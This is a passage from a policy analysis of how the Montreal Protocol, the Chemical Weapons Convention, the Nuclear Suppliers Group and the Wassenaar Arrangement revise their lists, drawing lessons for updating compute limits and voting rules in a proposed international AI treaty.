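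FLOP can be counted just as tonnes of CFCs can, but a secret training run leaves no gas in the air for foreign scientists to sample, so inspectors would depend on access to data centres and records of chips. Annual reports would come too late, since a training run can finish within weeks. A small breach could also matter much more, because one illegal training run might produce the model that the treaty exists to prevent, whereas a country that exceeds its CFC limit by 5% adds only a little to the ozone damage.

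FLOPs are a less stable unit for a treaty limit than tonnes of CFCs. A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage today as it did in 1987, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol could lower the limit to zero and stop. A compute treaty that permits some training has no such final limit, because the same number of FLOPs produces a more capable model every year.

In 1987, industry had no cheap replacement ready for many uses of CFCs, and companies were reluctant to accept controls. Replacements followed, and each one made the next cut cheaper. The parties allowed exemptions where replacements were missing. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because effective alternatives are lacking.

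The incentive to invent replacements for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol, but the incentive to find substitutes for compute would weaken a treaty that limits it. The main substitute for more compute is a better algorithm, which lets an AI company train with less. Users may be content with smaller specialised models for many tasks, and those would be a genuine substitute, but they would not satisfy a company or government that wants the most capable model.

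A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. Negotiators could also concentrate on a few governments, because the Protocol could enter into force with only 11 ratifications, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.

The largest AI training runs are at least as concentrated as CFC production was, mainly in the United States and China. But a run at MIRI's limit costs far less, and each cut in the limit brings smaller developers under the ban, whereas cutting the CFC limit did not create new producers to police. Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than training, which is a reason for a compute treaty to control chips as well.

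The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in complying. The amendment also lets a developing country report that it cannot comply because funding or technology transfer has fallen short. The other parties cannot then begin non-compliance proceedings until their next meeting has considered the matter. These provisions gave governments that accepted future cuts some assurance that help would grow with their obligations.

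The parties still negotiate the amount of funding. The treaty's technical panel estimated needs of $1.28 to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, while donors pointed to large unspent balances. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $360 million in new money.

A compute limit would cost most poor countries little at first, because few of them train large models. They might still fear permanent dependence on foreign AI, and a fund could pay for access to approved models or computing capacity. But wealthy companies in the United States and China would lose the most, and a fund modelled on the ozone fund would do little to change how those two governments weigh the limit.

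The Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out means losing suppliers and customers. The London Amendment extended the ban to parties that have not accepted the controls on a particular chemical, which gives them a reason to ratify amendments. In November 2025 the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with a member for the first time, after North Korea repeatedly exceeded its limits.

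The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members are the condition that carries over best to an AI treaty, because members could refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it. The restrictions would work more slowly, though, because refrigerator factories needed fresh supplies of CFCs, while chips keep working for years and better algorithms let their owners do more with them. Members would also have to stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centres, and trained models can cross borders as files. Trade limits would put the least pressure on countries that make their own chips, such as China, whose membership the treaty would need most.

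## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention change its lists of chemicals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its members can add a chemical to the treaty's lists by a decision that binds all of them, without new ratifications, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol need a ratified amendment to control a new chemical. The convention's members first changed the lists in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents.

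The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty. All 193 member states meet at its annual Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General heads its staff, the Technical Secretariat.

### The three schedules and the general ban

The lists, called schedules, are in the convention's Annex on Chemicals. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's authority for the convention (NACWC), the choice of chemicals depended on toxicity, past use in war and commercial value.

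| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or no uses except as weapons or in making them | Sarin, mustard gas |
| 2 | Possible weapons or ingredients, with smaller-scale peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
| 3 | Possible weapons or ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in making plastics |

Schedule 1 has the strictest rules. A state may do declarable work with these chemicals only at one small production facility, one other facility for protective purposes, and facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must describe each facility to the OPCW, report past and planned activities every year, accept inspections and give notice of transfers to other members. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) mentions an exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total for research, medical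 or pharmaceutical purposes.

The ban covers far more than the chemicals on the schedules. Article II defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless its owner intends it for a purpose the convention permits. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. An army that drops chlorine on people breaks the treaty, even though chlorine is on no schedule and a city may use it to treat water. The schedules only identify which chemicals need declarations and inspections. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

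### Article XV step by step

Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must make all changes to the Annex on Chemicals through a simplified procedure that needs no ratification (paragraphs 4 and 5). An ordinary amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, with nobody voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Members may also use the simplified procedure for most of the other annexes, but only for "matters of an administrative or technical nature". They may never use it for the rules on challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice.

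The simplified procedure has these steps:

1. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it to all members.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates what the change would mean for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject the proposal. Members acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days.
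4. If no member objects within 90 days of receiving the recommendation, it becomes final.
5. If any member objects, the Conference decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies members of an approved change, which takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council recommended or the Conference chose another period.

The 60 days in step 2 and the 90 days in step 3 overlap, because the OPCW counts both from the day the proposal arrives. The table shows the total time for each possible route. Only the last row includes the few days needed to send notices.

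| Route | Proposal to recommendation | Recommendation to approval | Approval to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council recommends at once, nobody objects | 0 days | 90 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| Council uses all its time, nobody objects | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| A member objects on the last day, just after a Conference | 90 days | About 455 days | 180 days | About 2 years |
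| Novichok listing, 2018–2020 | 90 days | 317 days | 193 days | 600 days |

The Council can shorten the last stage by recommending an earlier date, but nobody can shorten the 90-day period for objections. In 600 days, algorithmic efficiency would rise about sixfold at MIRI's rate of threefold a year, and 19-fold at the rate of sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

An objection delays a change but does not veto it, because the Conference can overrule the objector by a two-thirds vote. Under the similar 90-day clause for amendments in MIRI's September draft, a single rejection blocks the amendment. Abstentions do not count in the Conference vote, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. The Council needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so abstaining there has the same effect as voting against.

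### The Novichok listing

Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the Convention's lists, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and spreading knowledge of a new weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, later published the agents' chemical structures in a book.

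On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. On 30 June, the same agent, in a discarded perfume bottle, poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

Several governments called for a change to the schedules in April 2018, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft one. Kelle (2022) points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that these governments did not fully appreciate that a member had to make a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack. MIRI's drafts avoid this delay by letting their own Director-General start a revision.

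The joint proposal covered two large families of Novichoks. It defined each by a general formula, so that swapping one side chain for another would not take a chemical off the list. Russia submitted a rival proposal at the end of November with five groups of chemicals:

- two small subsets of the families in the joint proposal;
- a single Novichok outside those families;
- carbamates, a different type of nerve agent that the United States had researched but never made into weapons;
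- a group that some writers had described as Novichoks.

The two sides disagreed about how much evidence a listing requires. Shulgin (2019), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*, objected that the joint proposal used "abstract chemicals" as examples. One had a molecular mass of 657 grams per mole, compared with 224 for the substance found in Salisbury, and he doubted that it existed or was toxic. Speaking for Britain, Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart*, replied in effect that Russia's narrow definitions would leave out close relatives of the Salisbury agent. She also worried that terrorists could use details spread by Russia's papers. Listing broad families of chemicals is safer where a chemist can easily make a variant, and nobody had identified a peaceful use that it would obstruct.

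The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, 90 days after it arrived. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019). On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the Secretariat had found that its fifth group of chemicals did not meet the written criteria for Schedule 1. Stewart said Britain could accept the other four groups.

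That vote exposed a gap in Article XV. The Secretariat treated it as a recommendation to reject the proposal and started the 90-day clock. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) argues that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption. This objection has merit, because if 20 of the 41 members favour a proposal and 21 oppose it, neither side has the 28 votes for a recommendation, and Article XV provides no next step. A compute treaty with a similar clause should specify what happens after a failed vote.

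Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April, five days before it would have become final. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals went to the Conference. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* quotes the British ambassador calling Russia's move a "cynical attempt" to weaken the OPCW. The four sponsors held talks but failed to merge the texts, though Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals from its proposal in September.

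The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that nobody asked to speak and that the chair gavelled both decisions through together. The Director-General sent the notification on 10 December, and the changes took effect for every member on 7 June 2020.

Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier. The delay led to a longer list, with the carbamates and one more Novichok. It also let the Conference avoid a contested vote, so the case does not show how a powerful state would behave after losing one.

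### Work already under way

The convention has no explicit rules for a laboratory that is already working with a chemical when members list it. The OPCW Secretariat filled this gap with its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Existing facilities could keep working, but their governments had to declare by 2 October 2020 any activities that would continue in 2021. New facilities had to give 180 days' notice before starting. MIRI's drafts have no transitional rule for training runs. A rule like the OPCW's would spare developers a sudden halt, but a treaty body that lowered its limit in an emergency would probably want to stop the runs that such a rule protects.

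Advance notice also gives people time to act before the new rules apply. States did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018 Russia announced the demolition of Shikhany, the site where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks were first developed. If Russia finished before June 2020, it would have nothing to declare there. AI developers could exploit a notice period more easily. In 180 days at full speed, a thousand H100 chips could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, all legally, before the lower limit took effect.

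### Would a lower compute limit be a "technical" change?

The sponsors called the Novichok listing a technical change, and it required little sacrifice from anyone. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, and the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for these agents. Even from Russia's longer list, the Secretariat did not expect a significant increase in inspections, according to the OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019).

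A cut in a compute limit has a much larger effect on what states may allow. If the limit falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, a government must forbid a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP that it could previously license, and a company might lose a product it had planned for years. In ordinary language that is a substantive change, even though only one digit of the treaty's text changes.

The best argument for calling a cut in the compute limit technical is that it can preserve the limit's purpose. Suppose that members chose 10²⁴ FLOP to stop models above a certain capability, and that efficiency has since risen fourfold. Cutting the limit to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP would return the maximum permitted capability to roughly the level members originally agreed to. Cutting it to 10²³ FLOP would also ban models they had agreed to permit. A treaty could treat the first cut as technical and require an amendment for the second.

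This test would be hard to apply because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. A government that disliked a cut could accept the principle but argue that the cut was too deep. The outcome would also depend on who judged the dispute. Under Article XV, the bodies that decide on a change also decide whether they have the power to make it. In the Novichok case, the Council and then the Conference each recorded that the joint proposal met the requirements of paragraph 4.

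Paragraph 4 of Article XV sends all changes to the Annex on Chemicals through the simplified procedure, so members do not have to agree that a new listing is technical. A compute treaty could likewise send every change to its lists of limits and equipment through one procedure, and name the subjects that always need an amendment, such as inspection rights and voting rules. The treaty could also cap how far the body that revises the limits can lower them each year, to stop it from banning nearly all AI training in one decision.

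Written criteria would restrain the body further. The Schedule 1 guidelines require members to consider whether a chemical is toxic enough, and otherwise suitable, to be used as a weapon. They gave opponents of Russia's fifth group of chemicals a reason to object that did not depend on who had proposed it. MIRI's drafts have no comparable test for routine cuts to the compute limit. A compute treaty could require published measurements of efficiency, or of the capabilities of models trained near the limit.

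### A general ban with an updatable list

Lists fall behind in chemistry too. In August 2020, two months after the new listings took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle reports that the OPCW identified a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Radio Svoboda's *Британия ввела санкции против разработчиков "Новичка" и эпибатидина* reports British sanctions over Novichok and epibatidine, and names both as poisons used on Navalny. Epibatidine is also absent from the Schedule 1 that members adopted in 2019. The general ban covers both poisons when people use them as weapons.

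An AI treaty could be built the same way. One article would forbid members to develop AI with certain dangerous capabilities, by any method. Inspectors would use the compute limit and the equipment lists to decide where to look. A developer who used a new technique to train a forbidden model below an outdated limit would still break the treaty. The EU has a milder version of this backstop, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

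The chemical ban depends on purpose, which is the weakest point in the comparison with AI. A government that fills artillery shells with a toxic chemical has made its intentions fairly clear, but an AI company may create a dangerous model while only wanting to sell a useful product. An AI ban would therefore have to depend on capability, which nobody can know for certain before training. Companies could not tell in advance whether a training run was legal, and inspectors would have no clear ground for stopping it.

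Members would also disagree about what a general ban covers. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a term that CBW Events describes as deliberately ambiguous so that negotiators could agree on the whole text. Governments argued for years over whether police may spray chemicals that act on the brain. In 2021 the Conference voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to treat such use as inconsistent with law enforcement (FDD, 2023). A phrase such as "dangerous capability" in an AI treaty would lead to similar disputes, and AI could advance a long way while governments argued.

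A general ban would be most useful after training, when inspectors can test the model. If a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP proved able to help people build biological weapons, members could order the developer to shut it down without first lowering the limit. The order would come too late if the developer had already released the model's parameters.

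## How do nuclear suppliers and other export-control groups update their lists?

Governments that export nuclear and other sensitive technology meet in informal groups and agree on a list by consensus. Each government then writes the list into its own law. The groups lack the legal power to change lists that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members. No government has to ratify a treaty, but none is legally obliged to follow the list either.

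### Why selling a listed item triggers safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under Article III(2), parties may supply countries without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, only if the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

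The NPT does not define "especially designed or prepared". In 1971, fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna to agree on a definition, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee (2026) says they agreed on two memoranda in 1972, which became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. For example, before a member sells a reactor to a country outside the NPT, the buyer must promise not to use the nuclear material for weapons, accept IAEA safeguards, and pass on the safeguards condition if it resells the reactor. A country that has accepted no other inspections may accept these to get the reactor. A compute treaty could use the same leverage by allowing large sales of AI chips only to data centres that admit inspectors.

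In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. The IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978 as circular INFCIRC/254, with a trigger list similar to the Zangger Committee's. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), since 1992 members have also required a buyer without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on the item it buys.

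### Iraq and the dual-use list

The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought industrial goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to build equipment that was on it.

In 1992 the NSG therefore adopted a second list, which the IAEA publishes as Part 2 of INFCIRC/254. It added about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. These are dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, so selling one does not trigger safeguards. The exporting government examines the buyer and may refuse a licence. If it does, it notifies the other members, who agree not to approve such a sale without consulting that government first.

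A state could evade a list of AI chips the way Iraq evaded the trigger list. If the list left out chipmaking machines, the state could import them and produce the chips at home. It could also import parts and build the machines itself, though that would be much harder.

### From a technical proposal to national law

The NSG has no secretariat. Its Technical Experts Group considers whether a listed parameter has become obsolete or a new technology is missing from the lists, but only when a more senior body, the Consultative Group, asks it to. The experts send their recommendations to the Consultative Group, which reports to an annual plenary meeting of all members. If every government agrees to a change, the chair asks the IAEA to publish the new text. Members created the experts group in 2013, at the end of a three-year review of both lists that produced 54 amendments.

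The group can also decide between plenaries by "silent approval", which presumably means a proposal passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* mentions one such decision from December 2009.

The Zangger Committee's latest update, in November 2025, concerned deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and heavy water, which contains it. Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets some reactors run on natural, unenriched uranium and produce plutonium. But manufacturers also use deuterium in electronics and medicines. Under the 2025 text, members control exports of either substance only if it is for use in a nuclear reactor. The committee also updated its description of the plants that produce heavy water. It had previously clarified the entry for deuterium and heavy water in 2017 and a similar exemption for graphite in 2020.

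These exemptions spare harmless sales, but the exporting government has to find out what the buyer plans to do. Exempting AI chips by purpose would be riskier, because the owner of a cluster bought for weather forecasting can switch it to AI training by loading different software.

After a list changes, each government amends its own rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group encourages members to act promptly but accepts that the timing varies. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the United States enacted changes from the plenaries of June 2019 and June 2022, 50 and 14 months later. An earlier US rule implemented decisions from 2005, 2012 and 2013 together, so the oldest took at least eight years to enter US rules. At the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys from AI chips roughly quadruples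 in 50 months.

The groups' guidelines and lists are not legally binding. NSG members promise to apply the guidelines through their own laws, and each decides on its own export licences. The Zangger Committee's understandings "have no status in international law", according to a text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). Article III(2) of the NPT does bind the treaty's parties, so a party that supplied a reactor without the required safeguards would break the treaty even if the committee had never listed reactors. Selling a dual-use machine tool against the NSG guidelines would usually break only a political promise.

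A compute treaty could likewise include a binding ban on supplying AI chips or chipmaking machines to unmonitored facilities, with an informal list of the items covered. If one member blocked an update to the list, the ban would still apply to unlisted items, as the general ban on chemical weapons does, though members could disagree about which unlisted items it covered.

### Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement

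The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, keeps lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including computers, chips and chipmaking equipment. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, and any of them can block a change. At the December 2021 plenary, the last before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members could still agree to control advanced technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* reports that they added software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, which some of the most advanced chips use.

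Since invading Ukraine, Russia has vetoed several additions to the list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes that the export-control groups agreed in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. Members could still agree on minor corrections, but not on some of the new technologies that most of them wanted to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

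WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. The think tank analysis behind that report also criticised Wassenaar for requiring unanimity and holding only one plenary a year.

### Controls outside the group

Other members got around the veto by adopting the blocked controls nationally. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the countries that did so, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* adds the United Kingdom. The national lists differed in wording, legal form and coverage, so an exporter might need a licence in one EU country but not in another.

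In May 2025 the EU's member states told the Commission that they had all committed, including as Wassenaar members, to control additional items. The Commission added these items to the EU's common list by a delegated act, the same type of measure it can use to change the AI Act's compute threshold. The additions took effect on 15 November 2025, less than six months after the states' message. Their code numbers are in the 500s, which distinguishes them from items that the international groups have agreed on.

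EU law lets the Commission update the EU's control list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of export-control groups. The Commission interprets this to include commitments that Wassenaar never adopted. That is a generous interpretation, but every member state had accepted the commitments, and either the Parliament or the Council could have objected. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses of the delegated power since 2021 and seeks a five-year extension.

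A second round followed in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was adding some advanced computing chips to the list, along with equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the new list took effect on 20 November and also covers machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in chipmaking.

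Some countries still keep their own lists alongside the common one. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a July compilation that includes Dutch entries for chipmaking equipment and Finnish entries for graphics processors. Other EU countries can require licences for the same items. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states are adopting controls that Russia blocked.

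The veto delayed these governments but did not stop them. The EU adopted its first common controls on the blocked items more than three and a half years after the invasion. The governments could work around the veto because Russia makes few of these goods. If the Netherlands had refused to control EUV machines, its allies could not have made up for it, because the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer.

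### Which parameters a chip list would contain

Most entries give numbers so that exporters can tell from a product's specifications whether it is listed. Both the number and its unit can become outdated, as in Wassenaar's entry for computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that members replaced their old measure of speed with Adjusted Peak Performance in December 2005. As ordinary computers became faster, members loosened the control by raising the threshold in 2009 and again in 2015. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) sets the threshold at 70 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Adjusted Peak Performance counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a powerful AI chip can get a low score.

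US controls on AI chips show how designers can respond to a threshold by making chips that fall below it. The first rule, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits) and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia then made the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these parameters and dropped the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just below a new threshold of 2,400.

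| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Score | Connection | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Not yet on sale | No |

The 2023 rule also used performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the threshold. But the rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which suited it to running trained models.

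An entry can also combine parameters so that lowering one is not enough to escape control. The EU's entry for quantum computers sets a maximum error rate that rises with the number of qubits, their basic units. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs an export licence only if its error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, while one with 100 to 199 needs a licence if its error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. A machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. A chip entry could similarly combine processing speed with memory speed. Designers would still look for ways to fall just outside the limits, since a machine with an error rate of 2 in 10,000 escapes control with 99 qubits but not with 100.

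A treaty that counts total computing capacity would make such designs less useful. By processing speed, an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep about 107 H20s under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster. The treaty would still need a minimum threshold to avoid covering every laptop. A conversion based on processing speed alone would also undervalue chips with fast memory.

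The NSG added a catch-all control in 2004. It gives governments a basis to control nuclear-related items that are on neither list if the buyer may intend them for a weapons programme. For AI, a government could use a similar rule to stop a shipment of unlisted chips, but only if it already knew or suspected that the buyer was planning an illegal training run.

### When a major producer is outside the group

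China belongs to the Zangger Committee but not to Wassenaar. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a Wassenaar member either. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep militarily important chipmaking machines from China. A few governments can do this while China depends on foreign machines. Once Chinese companies can make equivalent machines, the controls lose most of their effect on China, and those companies can also sell to other countries that these governments refuse to supply.

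The NSG bargained with India, an important outsider that never joined the NPT. In 2008, the group allowed members to supply India's civilian nuclear facilities if these were under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from the rest, follow the NSG's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Suppliers could offer China a similar bargain while it still needs foreign chips, providing them in exchange for inspections of its data centres.

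Informal coordination is more promising for updating equipment lists than for lowering a compute limit. A few governments control the supply of advanced chipmaking machines, so their controls have some effect even if other governments act late. A compute limit has to change everywhere at once, and delays like those of 14 and 50 months in the United States would undermine it.

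## Who should vote on a revision, and by what majority?

Export-control groups decide by consensus, but governments that want stricter controls can adopt them alone. A compute limit protects members only if it changes for all of them, so the treaty needs a rule for cases where some members object. Under MIRI's September 2025 draft, six governments can change the limit, while under its November draft, one government can stop any change.

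In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They say this is because it is hard to design a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests. This would be especially hard for a compute treaty, because the limit weakens while governments talk, and a government that loses a vote may have to stop work it considers vital to its security.

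### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who can block a cut | Who can lose | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | Nobody | Waits for the slowest government |
| Great-power veto | Any veto holder | Every state without a veto | Waits for the slowest veto holder |
| Simple majority | Half of those voting | Any state | Days, if the body can meet at short notice |
| Two-thirds majority | Just over a third of those voting | Any state with few allies | Slower, because it takes a larger coalition |
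| Double majority | Half of either group | Any single state | Slower, because it takes two coalitions |
| Votes weighted by computing capacity | The United States alone | Everybody else | As fast as the United States decides |
| Technical official, subject to veto | Any veto holder | Every state without a veto | The same day |

If members hold n votes in total and a change needs k of them, then n − k + 1 votes can block it. For example, the OPCW's council needs 28 of its 41 votes to make a decision, so 14 members can stop one. A state with enough votes to block a change by itself has a veto, even if the treaty doesn't use that word.

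Requiring consensus protects every member but produces weak cuts. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a system in which AI chips would enforce rules that governments update jointly. They point out that if every government must approve an update, the one most willing to take risks determines the pace. Suppose three governments want to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP, one to 10²³, one to 3 × 10²³ and one to 8 × 10²³. The largest cut all three would accept is to 8 × 10²³, a reduction of a fifth. Adding a fourth government with a veto could make the cut smaller but never larger.

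In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have formal voting rules in their charters, though many also decide by consensus. The Montreal Protocol's parties decide by consensus under the threat of a vote.

Another version of unanimity lets a member abstain without blocking the decision. Researchers writing for the World Economic Forum (2015) reported strong support for the claim that this rule is superior. It would let a government accept a cut in the compute limit without publicly endorsing it, much as Russia did when the OPCW's council recommended the first Novichok listing.

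A great-power veto lets only a few states block a revision, and the treaty has to name them. The obvious candidates are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, a group chosen in 1945. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan now play only a marginal role in hosting AI supercomputers. Giving Britain, France and Russia vetoes would let three more states block a cut and would probably add little computing capacity to the agreement. The Netherlands would have a better claim, because chip factories depend on Dutch machines. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would allow for this, since under it the United States and China may admit states with particular leverage over AI development.

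### Votes by computing capacity

States have long disputed whether votes should reflect what each member contributes. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring pattern in which rich states demand more power because they pay more, while poor states appeal to sovereign equality. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank weight votes largely by financial stake, and a compute treaty could weight them by the number of AI chips each member has.

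Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If votes followed these shares, the United States could pass or block any change alone under a simple or two-thirds majority. China could block a change alone only if the treaty required more than 90% of the votes, so it would have little reason to join a treaty that weighted votes this way.

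Governments would also dispute the shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, about half the share China would have if chips were counted by location. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data are opaque. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's capacity in its central estimate. To claim votes for those chips, China would have to admit it has them. Weighted votes would also reward governments for acquiring more chips, which would make a limit harder to police.

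Posner and Sykes suggest that quadratic voting could in theory resolve the conflict between efficiency and protection. Each state would receive a budget of credits, and casting n votes on one question would use n² credits. A state could cast ten votes against a cut it considered disastrous, but this would use 100 credits, enough for single votes on a hundred other questions. They concede that the method may be too new for governments to adopt soon. It is also better suited to bodies that settle many moderately important questions than to one that makes a single momentous decision each year.

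### Six votes in one draft, one veto in the other

The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a majority of council members present and voting to change a limit, so six votes are enough if only the quorum of ten out of fifteen attends. A tie leaves the limit unchanged. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", members who abstain are not counted, so if three of the ten abstain, four votes are enough.

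The five permanent members could not block a change by walking out together, because the ten elected members would still make a quorum. Six of those ten could then set the limit for the United States and China, even if none of the six had a large chip cluster.

But any six members who would lose a vote can block the change by staying away, because the nine who remain are one short of a quorum. If the six stay away for 30 days, an emergency cut lapses too. The drafters could require eight votes regardless of attendance and drop the quorum for these decisions. Six members could then no longer bind the rest, and nine could act without the other six.

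In the November draft, n and k are both 2, so a single vote can block a revision. If the United States and China admitted three more members to the council, each of the five governments could stop a cut, and the other parties could not overrule any of them, even by acting together.

### What happens if members do not decide

Voting rules usually determine how a proposal passes, but a treaty also has to specify what happens when members don't respond or can't agree. A change might lapse unless every member approves it, or it might stand unless a member vetoes it. Both rules give each government a veto, but a government that does nothing blocks the change under the first rule and allows it under the second.

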